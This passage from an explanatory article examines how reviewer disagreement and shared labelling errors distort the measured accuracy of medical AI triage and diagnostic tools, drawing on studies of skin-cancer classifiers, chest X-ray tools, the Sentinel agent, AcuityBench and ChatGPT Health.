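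Take a slightly worse tool than the one above, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, exactly as good as the reviewers. Its measured accuracy depends heavily on how many of the reviewers' 60 wrong labels it repeats:

| Wrong labels the tool repeats | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Only as many as chance would produce | 74.5% | 92.8% |
| Half | 86.4% | 96.2% |
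| All | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, a tool that misses one in ten patients who need care looks perfect. The middle row may be more worrying in practice. Its tool scores higher than the better tool from the first example (measured sensitivity 78.6%) only because it shares more of the reviewers' mistakes. In this example, measured specificity is too high once the tool repeats about a third of the wrong labels, and measured sensitivity is too high once it repeats nearly two-thirds.

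To test whether people and machines fail on the same cases, researchers need a correct answer that comes from neither. For skin cancer, a pathologist can provide that answer by examining the tissue. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (April 2026) trained five image-recognition networks, two ResNets and three EfficientNets, on a large public collection of skin photographs taken through a magnifying instrument. All five networks misclassified the same 823 images. When the researchers shuffled each network's errors at random, the number of images that all five got wrong was almost always between 0 and 3.

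The networks had learned from the same data, which could explain much of that overlap. So Cino and colleagues showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 of the difficult images and 80 easy ones that every network had got right. The dermatologists' answers matched the reference diagnosis for 66.2% of the easy images and 29.6% of the difficult ones. Faulty labels are unlikely to explain the lower figure, because the diagnosis came from a tissue examination for 245 of the 254 difficult images whose source the researchers could trace.

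Melanoma was the most dangerous diagnosis in the set. The dermatologists reached a majority view on 58 of the difficult melanomas, and for 27 of them that view was not melanoma. All five networks had missed the same 27. A study that used the dermatologists' majority as its reference label would have marked the networks correct for not calling those 27 melanoma.

The study can't show how common shared errors are overall, because it selected images that the networks had got wrong and compared them with the easiest ones. Poor photographs also explain some of the shared errors. The dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose. Similarly, in triage, a sparse record gives both the reviewer and the tool little information.

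### Expert labels against pathology

A Korean study measured the effect on a commercial tool directly. Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, collected 100 chest X-rays, 50 from patients with lung cancer that pathologists had confirmed and 50 from people whose CT scans were normal. Ten chest radiologists read the X-rays separately, and the researchers combined their answers in several ways. They then scored the tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, against each set of expert labels and against the confirmed diagnosis. These are some of the results, from January 2023:

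| Reference | Cancers it caught | Tool's sensitivity | Tool's specificity | Tool's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | all | 82.6% | 100% | 91.0% |
| Most experienced radiologist | 70.2% | 87.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Majority vote of seven | 68.8% | 94.6% | 85.5% | 88.6% |
| Discussion between two | 62.2% | 97.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Statistical weighting of all ten | 72.6% | 97.4% | 90.0% | 92.7% |

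Every set of expert labels overstated the tool's sensitivity and understated its specificity. Neither the seven-person majority nor the tool ever called a healthy person's X-ray abnormal, so every "false alarm" counted against the tool under the majority vote was a cancer that the majority had missed.

The tool and the radiologists tended to miss the same cancers, which raised the tool's measured sensitivity. Every case that the majority vote labeled as cancer was a true cancer, so the tool's sensitivity against the vote would have stayed at about 82.6% if its misses had been unrelated to the radiologists' misses. Instead, it rose to 94.6%. The published rates imply that the tool found about 95% of the cancers that the majority had seen, but only about 56% of those that the majority had missed. Eight of the 50 cancers were not visible on the X-ray at all, and these drop out of the sensitivity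 calculation when nobody labels them as cancer.

Adding reviewers hardly helped. Votes of three radiologists caught 65.3% of the cancers on average, and votes of nine caught 68.0%. If the radiologists had missed cancers independently, going from three to nine should have raised the figure to about 74%. The smaller gain suggests that they tended to miss the same cancers.

Expert labels also hid much of the tool's benefit to its users. Ten other radiologists read the X-rays alone and then, a month later, with the tool's help. The tool raised their sensitivity by 6.4 points and their specificity by 3.5 when pathology was the reference. When the reference was the seven-person panel's vote, sensitivity rose by 2.8 points and specificity fell by 0.6. If the tool helped a radiologist find a cancer that the panel had missed, the correct finding was counted as an error under the panel's labels.

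Huh and colleagues' study included only 50 cancers, half of its X-rays were positive, and two of the researchers had received grants from the tool's maker. Its percentages won't apply to triage. The direction of the bias could also differ, because their experts' errors were mostly missed findings, while a cautious triage nurse may mostly overestimate urgency.

### From agreement to accuracy

Triage researchers rarely have a pathologist to settle the matter, but they can often measure how much their reviewers agree. Agreement does carry some information about accuracy. Suppose two reviewers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is:

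A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for *a* gives a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2. If the two reviewers agree on 80% of cases, each is right about 89% of the time. By the arithmetic in the earlier voting example, a majority of three such reviewers is right about 96% of the time.

| Two reviewers agree on | Each is right on | Majority of three is right on |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |
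| 90% | 95% | 99% |

The equation has a second solution, because two reviewers who were each *wrong* 89% of the time would also agree on 80% of cases. The calculation therefore has to assume that reviewers do better than guessing. It also assumes that they are equally accurate on positive and negative cases. The two reviewers at Hospital 1 in the earlier example agreed on 85% of charts, which would make each about 92% accurate, but most of that agreement was on fairly healthy patients. They could be much less accurate on the patients who needed a hospitalist.

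The most important assumption is that reviewers are independent, but Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove a result that doesn't need it and also holds for questions with more than two answers. If one reviewer being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Two reviewers always agree when both are right, so if they have the same accuracy a, their agreement rate A is at least a², and a is at most √A.

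If reviewers agree on 80% of cases and each case has one right label, a typical reviewer is right at most about 89% of the time. Assuming that reviewers make mistakes independently also gives about 89%, so that estimate is roughly the best case. If reviewers share mistakes, their accuracy can be anywhere below it. In Kim and colleagues' study of the Sentinel monitoring agent, pairs of clinicians gave the same urgency level to 59.7% of readings. If each reading had one right level, a typical clinician in that study chose it at most about 77% of the time.

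Xu and colleagues also prove that a tool's score against pooled human labels is no higher than its true accuracy if, on mislabelled cases, the tool gives the right answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. For a yes-or-no question, this means the tool must be right on at least half of the mislabelled cases.

The Korean figures illustrate the condition. The tool found about 56% of the cancers that the majority vote had missed, and its accuracy against the vote (88.6%) was lower than its true accuracy (91.0%). It found only about 43% of the cancers that the statistical weighting had missed, and its accuracy against the weighted labels (92.7%) was higher than its true accuracy. The weighted labels were the closest to pathology of any in the study, but they were also the only ones that overstated the tool's overall accuracy. More accurate labels can still overstate a tool's accuracy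 if the tool shares their remaining mistakes.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

The table above suggests that a tool can match reviewers more often than they match each other. If two reviewers agree on 80% of cases and each is right on 89%, a tool that was always right would match either of them on 89%, and the majority label of three such reviewers on 96%. The agreement between two people may therefore not be the highest score a machine can reach, though many researchers treat it that way.

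Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested the claim with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated reviewers labelled cases using a single measurement. They were more likely to say yes when the measurement was higher, but each answer also depended a good deal on chance. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels, and then the model and the two reviewers labelled 100 new cases.

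Over 100 repetitions, the reviewers matched each other with an average F1 score of 0.58, while the model matched them with 0.67. (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and ignores true negatives.) Kappa was 0.16 between the reviewers and 0.35 between the model and the reviewers. The model agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with each other because it learned the rule both were following and applied it consistently, while each reviewer also made random errors that the other did not share.

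In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues made the reviewers more consistent, gave them different thresholds for saying yes, made some models as erratic as people, and hid part of the reviewers' information from some models. The model beat human agreement in 46 of 54 combinations of these settings. Because the researchers chose the settings, that count can't predict how often a real tool would beat human agreement. In all eight combinations where the model lost, the reviewers used information that it didn't have, and in seven of them it was also erratic. Many triage tools also lack information that people have, since a nurse at the bedside can see how ill a patient looks.

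A tool that scores above human agreement matches the reviewers better than they match one another. It may be right more often than they are, or it may have learned habits that the reviewers share, in which case its accuracy could be no better than theirs.

### Easy and hard cases

*The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how labels with little expert support can make a strong and a weak performer look alike. It assumes that another expert would give the majority answer on a case with a probability equal to the share of experts who back that answer. If 60% of experts back the majority answer on each of 100 cases, another expert would score 60 on average, and the chance of scoring at least 80 is 0.000016, or about one in 60,000. If 90% back it, the chance of scoring at least 80 is 99%.

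Someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions scores 50% on average. When 60% of experts back the majority answer, an expert scores 60% on average, 10 points above the guesser. When 90% do, the gap is 40 points. Small tests make the two harder to tell apart. With 10 cases, a guesser has a 5% chance of getting at least 8 right, and an expert has only a 17% chance at 60% agreement.

Elangovan and colleagues expect people and machines alike to score 60% on such cases, and they suggest that chance may explain why some models score higher. Chance can't explain the simulations by Richie and colleagues, where the model's advantage held on average over 100 runs. A tool's expected score can also exceed 60%. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would say yes to each X-ray in a set, and a tool always says yes. Against the majority of a five-person panel, the tool would match 68% of the labels and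 another radiologist 54%. Against a panel of 101, the tool would match about 98% and the radiologist 60%. The tool scores higher because it always gives the more popular answer, while each radiologist has a 40% chance of giving the other one.

Their practical advice is sounder. If a score falls below about 80%, they recommend reporting it separately for cases with high and low agreement, with the number of cases and the share of positives in each group. They applied this to 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had labelled each X-ray for a range of findings, and three others were the human comparison.

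For an enlarged heart, the three radiologists averaged an F1 of 0.68 against the majority label in the 2026 results, and Google's Gemini 3 Preview scored 0.66, close enough that researchers could easily have reported expert-level performance. On the 162 X-rays where all five labelling radiologists agreed, the three radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini scored 0.35.

The second gap is less dramatic than it looks because only six of the 162 X-rays (3.7%) showed an enlarged heart, compared with 30% of the full set. The published rates imply that Gemini found four of the six and raised 13 false alarms among the other 156. F1 ignores the 143 X-rays that Gemini correctly labelled as negative, so a few false alarms can halve it when positives are scarce. The gap in accuracy barely changed, from 0.06 on all 500 X-rays to 0.07 on those with full agreement.

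Another finding makes the argument far more convincingly. For medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the five radiologists were unanimous on 345 X-rays, of which 46% were positive:

| Labelling radiologists | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 Preview's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| Split 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
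| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |

On the most disputed X-rays, the people and the model looked about equally accurate. The model's large weakness was visible only where the labels were more reliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 7, 14 and 26 points as the labels became more reliable.

Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed about 201,000 German mammogram screenings, in which two doctors read each scan and a third opinion settled disagreements. This analysis adds little because no separate doctor was available for comparison, so the researchers drew one of the opinions that had produced the label. When the two doctors agreed, that opinion necessarily matched the label 100% of the time, so any tool would have compared poorly with it.

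High accuracy on unanimous cases is good evidence that a triage tool has the basic skill. But these cases tend to be easy, so the results don't show how the tool handles harder patients. A hospital may want the tool mainly for patients its staff are unsure about.

### Whose labels?

Many tools are trained on expert labels as well as scored against them, so the experts' disagreements affect how the tools behave. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, used ratings by 11 intensive care consultants in Glasgow. Each consultant had rated the same 60 patient snapshots from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six values: heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, the oxygen supplied, and the doses of two drugs that support blood pressure. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383.

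The researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that combines many simple decision trees, on each consultant's ratings. They ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a different intensive care database. Half the records came from patients within an hour of leaving the unit alive, and half from patients within an hour of death. The researchers treated A as the right answer for the first group and E for the second.

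The models disagreed with each other, as the consultants had. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and the lowest was −0.01. The model trained on one consultant's ratings gave an A to 1,070 of the 1,300 patients who were about to be discharged alive, while another consultant's model gave an A to 156. Overall accuracy ranged from 15% to 50%, although the method, the patients and the six measurements were identical.

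The consultants' judgement may not explain all of this. Two models trained on separate sets of 60 ratings by the same consultant would also differ somewhat, because 60 examples are very few. A patient may be seriously ill without dying within the hour, so a consultant's rating of D could be sensible and still count as wrong.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also tested majority voting, the usual remedy. A model trained on the majority rating of all 11 consultants was right on 25.4% of the records. A model trained on the majority rating of the three consultants whose own models best reproduced their ratings was right on 43.8%. The researchers conclude that a team should check how "learnable" each expert's ratings are before combining them.

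This seems a reasonable way to find careless raters, but it rewards consistency, so a consultant who always applied a mistaken rule would pass. The most learnable consultant's model matched 76.7% of that consultant's own ratings but was right on only 37.6% of the outside records. One of the three selected consultants produced a better model alone (50.1%) than all three did together. If a hospital had tested each model only against its own consultant's ratings, the scores would have run from 50% to 77%, and errors that a model shared with its consultant would have counted as correct.

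Disagreement can also make a score less certain without clearly moving it up or down. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied photographs of skin problems for which several dermatologists had each ranked the likely conditions from 419 possibilities. The usual method gives each first choice a weight of 1, each second choice a half and so on, then uses the condition with the highest total as the label. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 plausible versions of the dermatologists' combined opinion, and scored each classifier against all of them.

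For at least a quarter of the cases, the leading condition changed from one version of the reference labels to another. For one photograph, it was a haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) in some versions and a melanoma in others. One classifier left melanoma out of its three suggestions and received 70% or 52% of the credit for the case, depending on the statistical model. Another classifier listed both conditions and received at least 99%. Over the whole test set, a classifier's accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable versions, which is larger than the differences developers often compete over.

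Sorting the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk made the labels more certain on average, but many cases remained very uncertain. Triage tools usually assign similar levels, so using a short list of urgency levels doesn't remove the uncertainty from their reference labels.

Scoring against a single label typically gave higher figures than averaging over the 1,000 versions, and Stutz and colleagues conclude that standard evaluation overestimates performance. In the first example in this section, labelling errors instead lowered a good tool's measured accuracy. Two features of the skin study explain the difference. First, the classifiers were trained on the same weighted labels that the standard evaluation used, so they could have learned the quirks of those labels. Second, the averaging method uses the dermatologists' doubts as the only evidence about the right answer, so even a classifier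 that was more accurate than the dermatologists would lose points.

The same problem affects tools that return a list of possible answers instead of one. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023), researchers used majority-vote labels to set the length of lists of skin conditions so that the right condition would appear 72% of the time. When checked against the dermatologists' own answers, the lists fell short of that target by 10% on average, so a clinic relying on the 72% figure would have been overconfident in them.

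The size of all these effects depends on how reliable each dermatologist is assumed to be. If they were assumed to be completely reliable, the 1,000 versions would be identical and the results would show no uncertainty. Stutz and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with different assumptions, and found that the classifiers' accuracy and the certainty of the labels both fell as assumed reliability fell. A triage team could choose a sensible assumption by having some reviewers label the same charts twice, as the Sentinel reviewers did, although this would miss mistakes that a reviewer makes both times.

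## How can a tool be scored when more than one answer is defensible?

Reviewers would disagree about some patients even if they had all read every note and applied the same rules. When qualified reviewers remain split because more than one answer is defensible, the record is an *ambiguous case*, and scoring it against a single label will mark some reasonable answers wrong. Researchers have tried several other ways of scoring such cases, and the choice of method can greatly change a tool's result even when its answers stay the same.

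Kim and colleagues' March 2026 study of Sentinel, an agent run on Claude Opus 4.6, includes enough detail to show how a tool can be scored when more than one answer is defensible. Sentinel has four triage levels, and the top two, emergency and urgent, count as needing action. All the Sentinel scores below come from this study.

### Dropping the splits or taking the most urgent vote

For their main result, Kim and colleagues used the majority level as the label and dropped the 33 readings on which the three clinicians had chosen three different levels. They also scored all 500 readings against the most urgent level that any of the three had chosen. The published rates imply the counts in the right-hand column:

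| | Majority vote, three-way splits dropped | Most urgent vote |
|---|---|---|
| Readings scored | 467 | 500 |
| Readings needing action | 104 | 175 |
| Of these, Sentinel flagged | 92 (88.5%) | 140 (80.0%) |
| Readings needing no action | 363 | 325 |
| Of these, Sentinel left unflagged | 311 (85.7%) | 299 (92.0%) |

Using the most urgent vote as the label adds 71 readings to those needing action. Of these, 33 are three-way splits, and on the other 38 one clinician wanted action while the other two agreed on a lower level. Sentinel flagged 48 of the 71 (68%), so its sensitivity fell. Its specificity rose because 26 of its 52 false alarms now counted as correct.

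Dropping the 33 readings makes sense when scoring the choice among four levels, since no level had a majority. There is less reason to drop them when calculating sensitivity, because three clinicians always produce a majority on whether to act. Sentinel flagged 22 of the 33. Depending on how the clinicians voted, its sensitivity against the majority vote on all 500 readings could be from 80.0% to 90.5%.

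Using the most urgent vote as the label keeps every case, but, as with the "maximum sensitivity" rule for X-rays, one reviewer's false alarm becomes the label. This happens more often with larger panels. If each reviewer wrongly asks for action on 10% of harmless readings, and their mistakes are independent, a panel of three will label 27% of those readings as needing action and a panel of five will label 41%.

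### Accepting a neighbouring level

Sentinel chose the majority level for 69.4% of the 467 readings and came within one level for 95.9%. The second figure is weak evidence that Sentinel is useful, because more than half of the majority labels were "not an issue" and most of the rest were "monitor" or "urgent". A tool that answered "monitor" to everything would come within one level for 94.9% of the readings, while missing every emergency by two levels.

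Several studies discussed below use a stricter version of the rule, which accepts two neighbouring levels only for cases where reviewers found both defensible.

### Putting the tool in a clinician's place

A majority vote treats clinicians and tools differently, because each clinician's own rating helps to create the label. Kim and colleagues tried to correct this with a *leave-one-out* analysis. For each clinician in turn, they took the 250 readings that the clinician had rated and looked at the other two ratings. If those two agreed, their level became the label, and if they differed, the researchers left the reading out. They then scored the clinician and Sentinel against the same labels on the same readings:

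| Clinician left out | Readings kept, of 250 | Emergencies caught: clinician | Emergencies caught: Sentinel | Needing action, caught: clinician | Needing action, caught: Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 154 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 25 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Physician 2 | 135 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| Physician 3 | 153 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 16 of 26 | 23 of 26 |
| Nurse practitioner 1 | 161 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 16 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
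| Nurse practitioner 2 | 149 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Nurse practitioner 3 | 143 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| **All six** | 895 | 24 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 107 of 154 | 140 of 154 |

The second nurse practitioner caught 20 of the 21 readings needing action and Sentinel caught 19, so Kim and colleagues' conclusion that Sentinel beat every clinician on both measures is true only for emergencies.

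For each clinician, the analysis leaves out the 36% to 46% of readings on which the other two clinicians disagreed. Ambiguous cases are therefore the most likely to be excluded.

The total of 895 also counts 214 readings three times. All three clinicians agreed on these readings, so each one enters the total once for each clinician left out. Another 253 readings split two to one, and each enters once, when the dissenter is left out (3 × 214 + 253 = 895). Unanimous readings make up 72% of the total but only 43% of the original 500. The 40 emergencies in the total are 24 separate readings, eight of them counted three times.

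This way of counting also fixes the clinicians' combined score in advance. The clinician left out always matches the other two on a unanimous reading, and on a two-to-one split is always the dissenter and counts as wrong. Eight unanimous emergencies give 24 hits and 16 split ones give 16 misses, so the score is 24 of 40, or 60%. It measures how often a third clinician joins two who agree on an emergency, but not whether the dissenter was wrong.

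When each reading is counted once, Sentinel still caught 23 of the 24 emergencies, so the double counting doesn't create its advantage. It does make the result look more certain than it is, because the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 87% for 39 out of 40 but 79% for 23 out of 24. Sentinel also called 56 readings emergencies, and the majority agreed on 23 of them. In the leave-one-out analysis, it rated 18.9% of readings too urgent, compared with about 16% for the clinicians together.

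The total counts each unanimous reading three times and each split reading once, so the results for the two groups can be worked out separately. Sentinel chose the exact level for 176 of the 214 unanimous readings (82%) and 148 of the 253 with a two-to-one split (58%). These two figures are more useful than the combined 75.5%, which depends on that weighting.

A simpler comparison uses all 1,500 of the clinicians' individual ratings. Sentinel's level matched 62.1% of them, while pairs of clinicians matched each other 59.7% of the time. Sentinel therefore agreed with the clinicians slightly more often than they agreed with each other, a much more modest finding than 97.5% against 60%.

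Scoring a tool by the share of individual ratings it matches gives partial credit, as STABLEVAL does, but in proportion to the votes. An answer that two of three clinicians chose earns two-thirds of a point. On Sentinel's readings, a tool that always gave the most popular answer would have matched only 78.7% of the ratings, so no tool could have scored higher. This kind of score needs to be reported with its maximum.

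Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, argue for scoring models against the share of expert votes for each label, because with a majority label, an image that 6 of 10 experts called positive counts the same as one that all 10 called positive. When they rescored image-recognition models on skin photographs and chest X-rays this way, the ranking often changed, sometimes including first place. The new rankings also shifted less than the majority-label rankings when they resampled the annotations. They leave open whether a hospital would be better off with the model that ranks first under the new scoring.

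### AcuityBench

Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, built ambiguity into the test itself. They collected 914 cases from five public sources, including chatbot conversations, posts on a medical forum and written scenarios, and used one scale for all of them:

- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: book a doctor's visit some time in the coming weeks
- C: get to a doctor within a day or two
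- D: leave for the emergency department at once

The labels for 247 cases were converted from those that came with the source. Twenty emergency physicians rated the other 667, with five physicians rating each case, and could choose a boundary label such as C/D if both levels were defensible.

The researchers then sorted the cases by how far apart the five ratings were. For each pair of physicians, they squared the number of levels between the two ratings, counting a boundary label as agreeing with either of its levels, and then averaged over all pairs. The 217 cases with an average above 0.75 went into an ambiguous group. The remaining 450 and the 247 converted cases formed a consensus group of 697, of which 527 had a single level as their label and 170 had a boundary label.

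Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545 for all 667 rated cases, 0.863 for those in the consensus group and 0.041 for those in the ambiguous group. The last two figures are very weak evidence about the physicians, because sorting cases by agreement must produce high agreement in one group and almost none in the other. If three reviewers labeled 1,000 charts yes or no by tossing coins, they would agree unanimously on 250 charts on average. Sorted into a "consensus" group, those charts would have a kappa of 1 purely by chance, while the remaining 750 would have a kappa of −0.33.

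Physicians who played no part in the sorting can test whether the ambiguous cases are really ambiguous. In one such test by Linzmayer and colleagues, an emergency physician from outside the panel judged 20 of the most disputed cases and matched the panel's middle rating on 6. The sample is tiny, and several of the middle ratings were boundary labels that no single-letter rating could match, but the result is consistent with real ambiguity.

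The April 2026 tests gave these results for five of the twelve models on the 527 cases with a single level. Each model answered every case five times by choosing a letter and five times in free text. Another model, GPT-4.1, converted the free-text answers to levels. The researchers scored the most common of the five answers in each format.

| Model | Correct, choosing a letter | Undertriaged | Correct, free text | Undertriaged |
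|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.0% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 35.7% |

Half of these cases are emergencies, so a program that answered D every time would score 49.7%, only slightly below Llama 3.3 70B.

Linzmayer and colleagues accepted either level for the 170 boundary cases. GPT-5 mini gave an acceptable answer in 87.1% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85.3%. Among these acceptable answers, Gemini chose the more urgent level 74.5% of the time and GPT-5 mini 37.2%. For patients on the border between C and D, the more urgent level means going to an emergency department that night, and the less urgent one means waiting a day or two. When both levels are accepted, the score doesn't show this difference between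 the tools unless researchers also report which level each one chose.

The 217 ambiguous cases had no label to score against, so the researchers compared the spread of each model's five answers, given as letters, with the spread of the physicians' ratings. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of levels the model's answers would have to move to reproduce the physicians' spread. It ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 across the twelve models, none of which came close to a match. Pooling the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the distance to 0.74. Even so, more than half of the pooled answers fell on one level in 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, while the physicians' ratings were similarly concentrated in only 8.3%.

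It is harder to judge how serious this gap is, because five ratings are a small sample of medical opinion and a second panel would not match the first exactly. If 40% of all emergency physicians would answer B for a patient, 40% C and 20% D, two panels of five would differ by about 0.43 levels on average. If opinion were spread evenly over all four levels, they would differ by about 0.66. The models differ from the physicians by more than either figure, though they could not realistically have matched the panel exactly.

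It is also unclear whether a tool should reproduce the spread at all. To match the physicians in the 40–40–20 example, a tool would have to give the same patient different advice on different runs. A tool that answered C every time would be 0.6 levels away but arguably more useful. In April 2026, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen 2.5 7B tied for the smallest distance, although Qwen got only 58.4% of the single-level cases right. Comparing spreads seems better suited to tools that report their confidence than to tools that must give one answer.

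Linzmayer and colleagues also replaced one physician on each panel with a model and checked whether the panel's middle rating changed. It changed in 32% to 39% of replacements, depending on the model. Llama 3.3 70B changed it 36.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 36.5%, although GPT-4.1 was far more accurate on the single-level cases (76.8% against 53.3%). Interpreting these figures requires knowing how often swapping in another physician changes the middle rating.

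### "Clear" and "edge" cases in psychiatry

Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted their 112 psychiatric cases by a different rule. A case was *clear* if at least 75% of its clinicians chose the same level, and an *edge* case if all ratings, or all but one, fell on the same two neighbouring levels. The 62 clear cases had one correct answer each, and the 48 edge cases had two. The researchers excluded the other two cases when scoring against the clinicians' ratings.

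This rule and the one in AcuityBench can treat the same five ratings in opposite ways:

| Five ratings | AcuityBench | Psychiatric study |
|---|---|---|
| C, C, C, D, D | Consensus: only C is correct | Edge: C or D is correct |
| C, C, C, C, A | Ambiguous: no correct answer | Clear: only C is correct |
| B, C, C, D, D | Ambiguous: no correct answer | Edge: C or D is correct |

AcuityBench's distances depend mainly on how far apart the ratings are, so a three-to-two split between neighbouring levels never counts as ambiguous. A tool that answers D in the first row is marked as overtriaging even though two of five physicians agreed with it. The psychiatric rule handles that case better, but it does not account for how far a lone dissenter is from the others. A dissenter who thinks the patient can stay at home when four colleagues want a visit within two days may have spotted something or may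 have misread the case. Because "ambiguous" cases in one study and "edge" cases in the other are defined differently, scores on them are not comparable.

Weilnhammer and colleagues scored chatbots against both clinicians' ratings and the triage level each case was written to represent. In March 2026 they tested 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The chatbots undertriaged in 23 of 415 answers (5.5%) to cases written as emergencies, and in 35 of 430 answers (8.1%) to cases that at least 75% of clinicians had rated as emergencies. Neither rate is the true one, but the second doesn't depend on what the case writers intended.

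Sorting cases by agreement also helped explain why the chatbots did worst on cases written for level B (assessment within a week), where they were correct only 19.6% of the time. Clinicians agreed less on the two middle levels, so unclear cases could have lowered the score. But level B was still the worst among clear cases scored against the clinicians' labels, which suggests that the chatbots handle it badly.

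### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Acceptable ranges became part of a public argument in early 2026. On January 7, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that advises people on how soon to seek care. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases, reporting the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The cases covered 30 medical scenarios, each written with and without test results and examination findings. The researchers also varied the patient's race and gender, and whether the message contained a misleading remark or an obstacle to getting care, producing 960 answers. They used the four triage levels that AcuityBench later adopted.

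Three physicians used clinical guidelines to assign one correct triage level to half the cases and a range of two levels to the other half. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, a supplement to the study, gives the reasons. A patient with two brief episodes of arm numbness in a week has a suspected transient ischaemic attack and should see a specialist within 24 hours. Level C is defensible if a clinic can guarantee that appointment, and D is defensible because a chatbot can't check whether it can. For a former smoker with painless blood in the urine, the range is B or C, because guidelines allow a wait of two weeks but the risk of cancer is high.

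These judgements seem sensible. The physicians agreed very closely on the labels (Fleiss' kappa 0.90), but all three worked from guideline extracts that one of them had compiled, so the figure is weak evidence of what other physicians would have chosen.

The ranges had a large effect on the January 2026 scores. In the four cases where D was the only correct answer, ChatGPT Health gave it 48.4% of the time and undertriaged 51.6% of the time. In the 24 cases where C and D were both acceptable, including suspected appendicitis and internal bleeding, its answer was in range 99.5% of the time. A chatbot that never sent anyone to an emergency department would have scored 100% on those 24 cases.

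Those four cases came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health undertriaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32, so the 51.6% is an average of two very different results. One of the journal's reviewers objected to the small number of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this in their published replies and describe a further test on stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across all six scenarios, it undertriaged in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%.

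The same reviewer then remarked that the chatbot seemed to do better on emergencies than the paper had first suggested, and that 960 answers were not really 960 tests if changing the patient's details hardly affected them. That is right, at least for the cases with one correct answer. The study has closer to six observations than 192 for estimating how often the chatbot misses emergencies. Another reviewer thought the manuscript's title, which mentioned undertriage in consumer AI, was too general, and the published title is more neutral.

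Ramaswamy and colleagues nevertheless found an important failure in the asthma scenario, which the chatbot got wrong almost every time. In its explanations, the chatbot noted the warning signs and then reassured the patient because they could still speak in full sentences. The researchers argue that the model recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. This hypothesis is plausible, but only two scenarios tested that kind of danger, so it needs more cases.

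Reviewers also questioned the answer format. Each prompt told the chatbot to choose one letter, even if it would normally ask questions first. Real users don't do that, and a reviewer suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format lets anyone score the answers the same way, and listed it as a limitation. They also argued that their tidy, complete descriptions probably made the task easier than real use. That may be so, but the descriptions are separate from the answer format, and requiring one letter could raise or lower the error rate.

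Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, a separate group, tested the effect of answer format in a replication with newer models, which they summarise in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026). On the asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right in 0–24% of 25 attempts when they had to choose a letter and in 100% when they could answer freely. Two Claude models did no worse when they had to choose a letter. The largest failure in the original test can therefore depend on the answer format, at least for some models.

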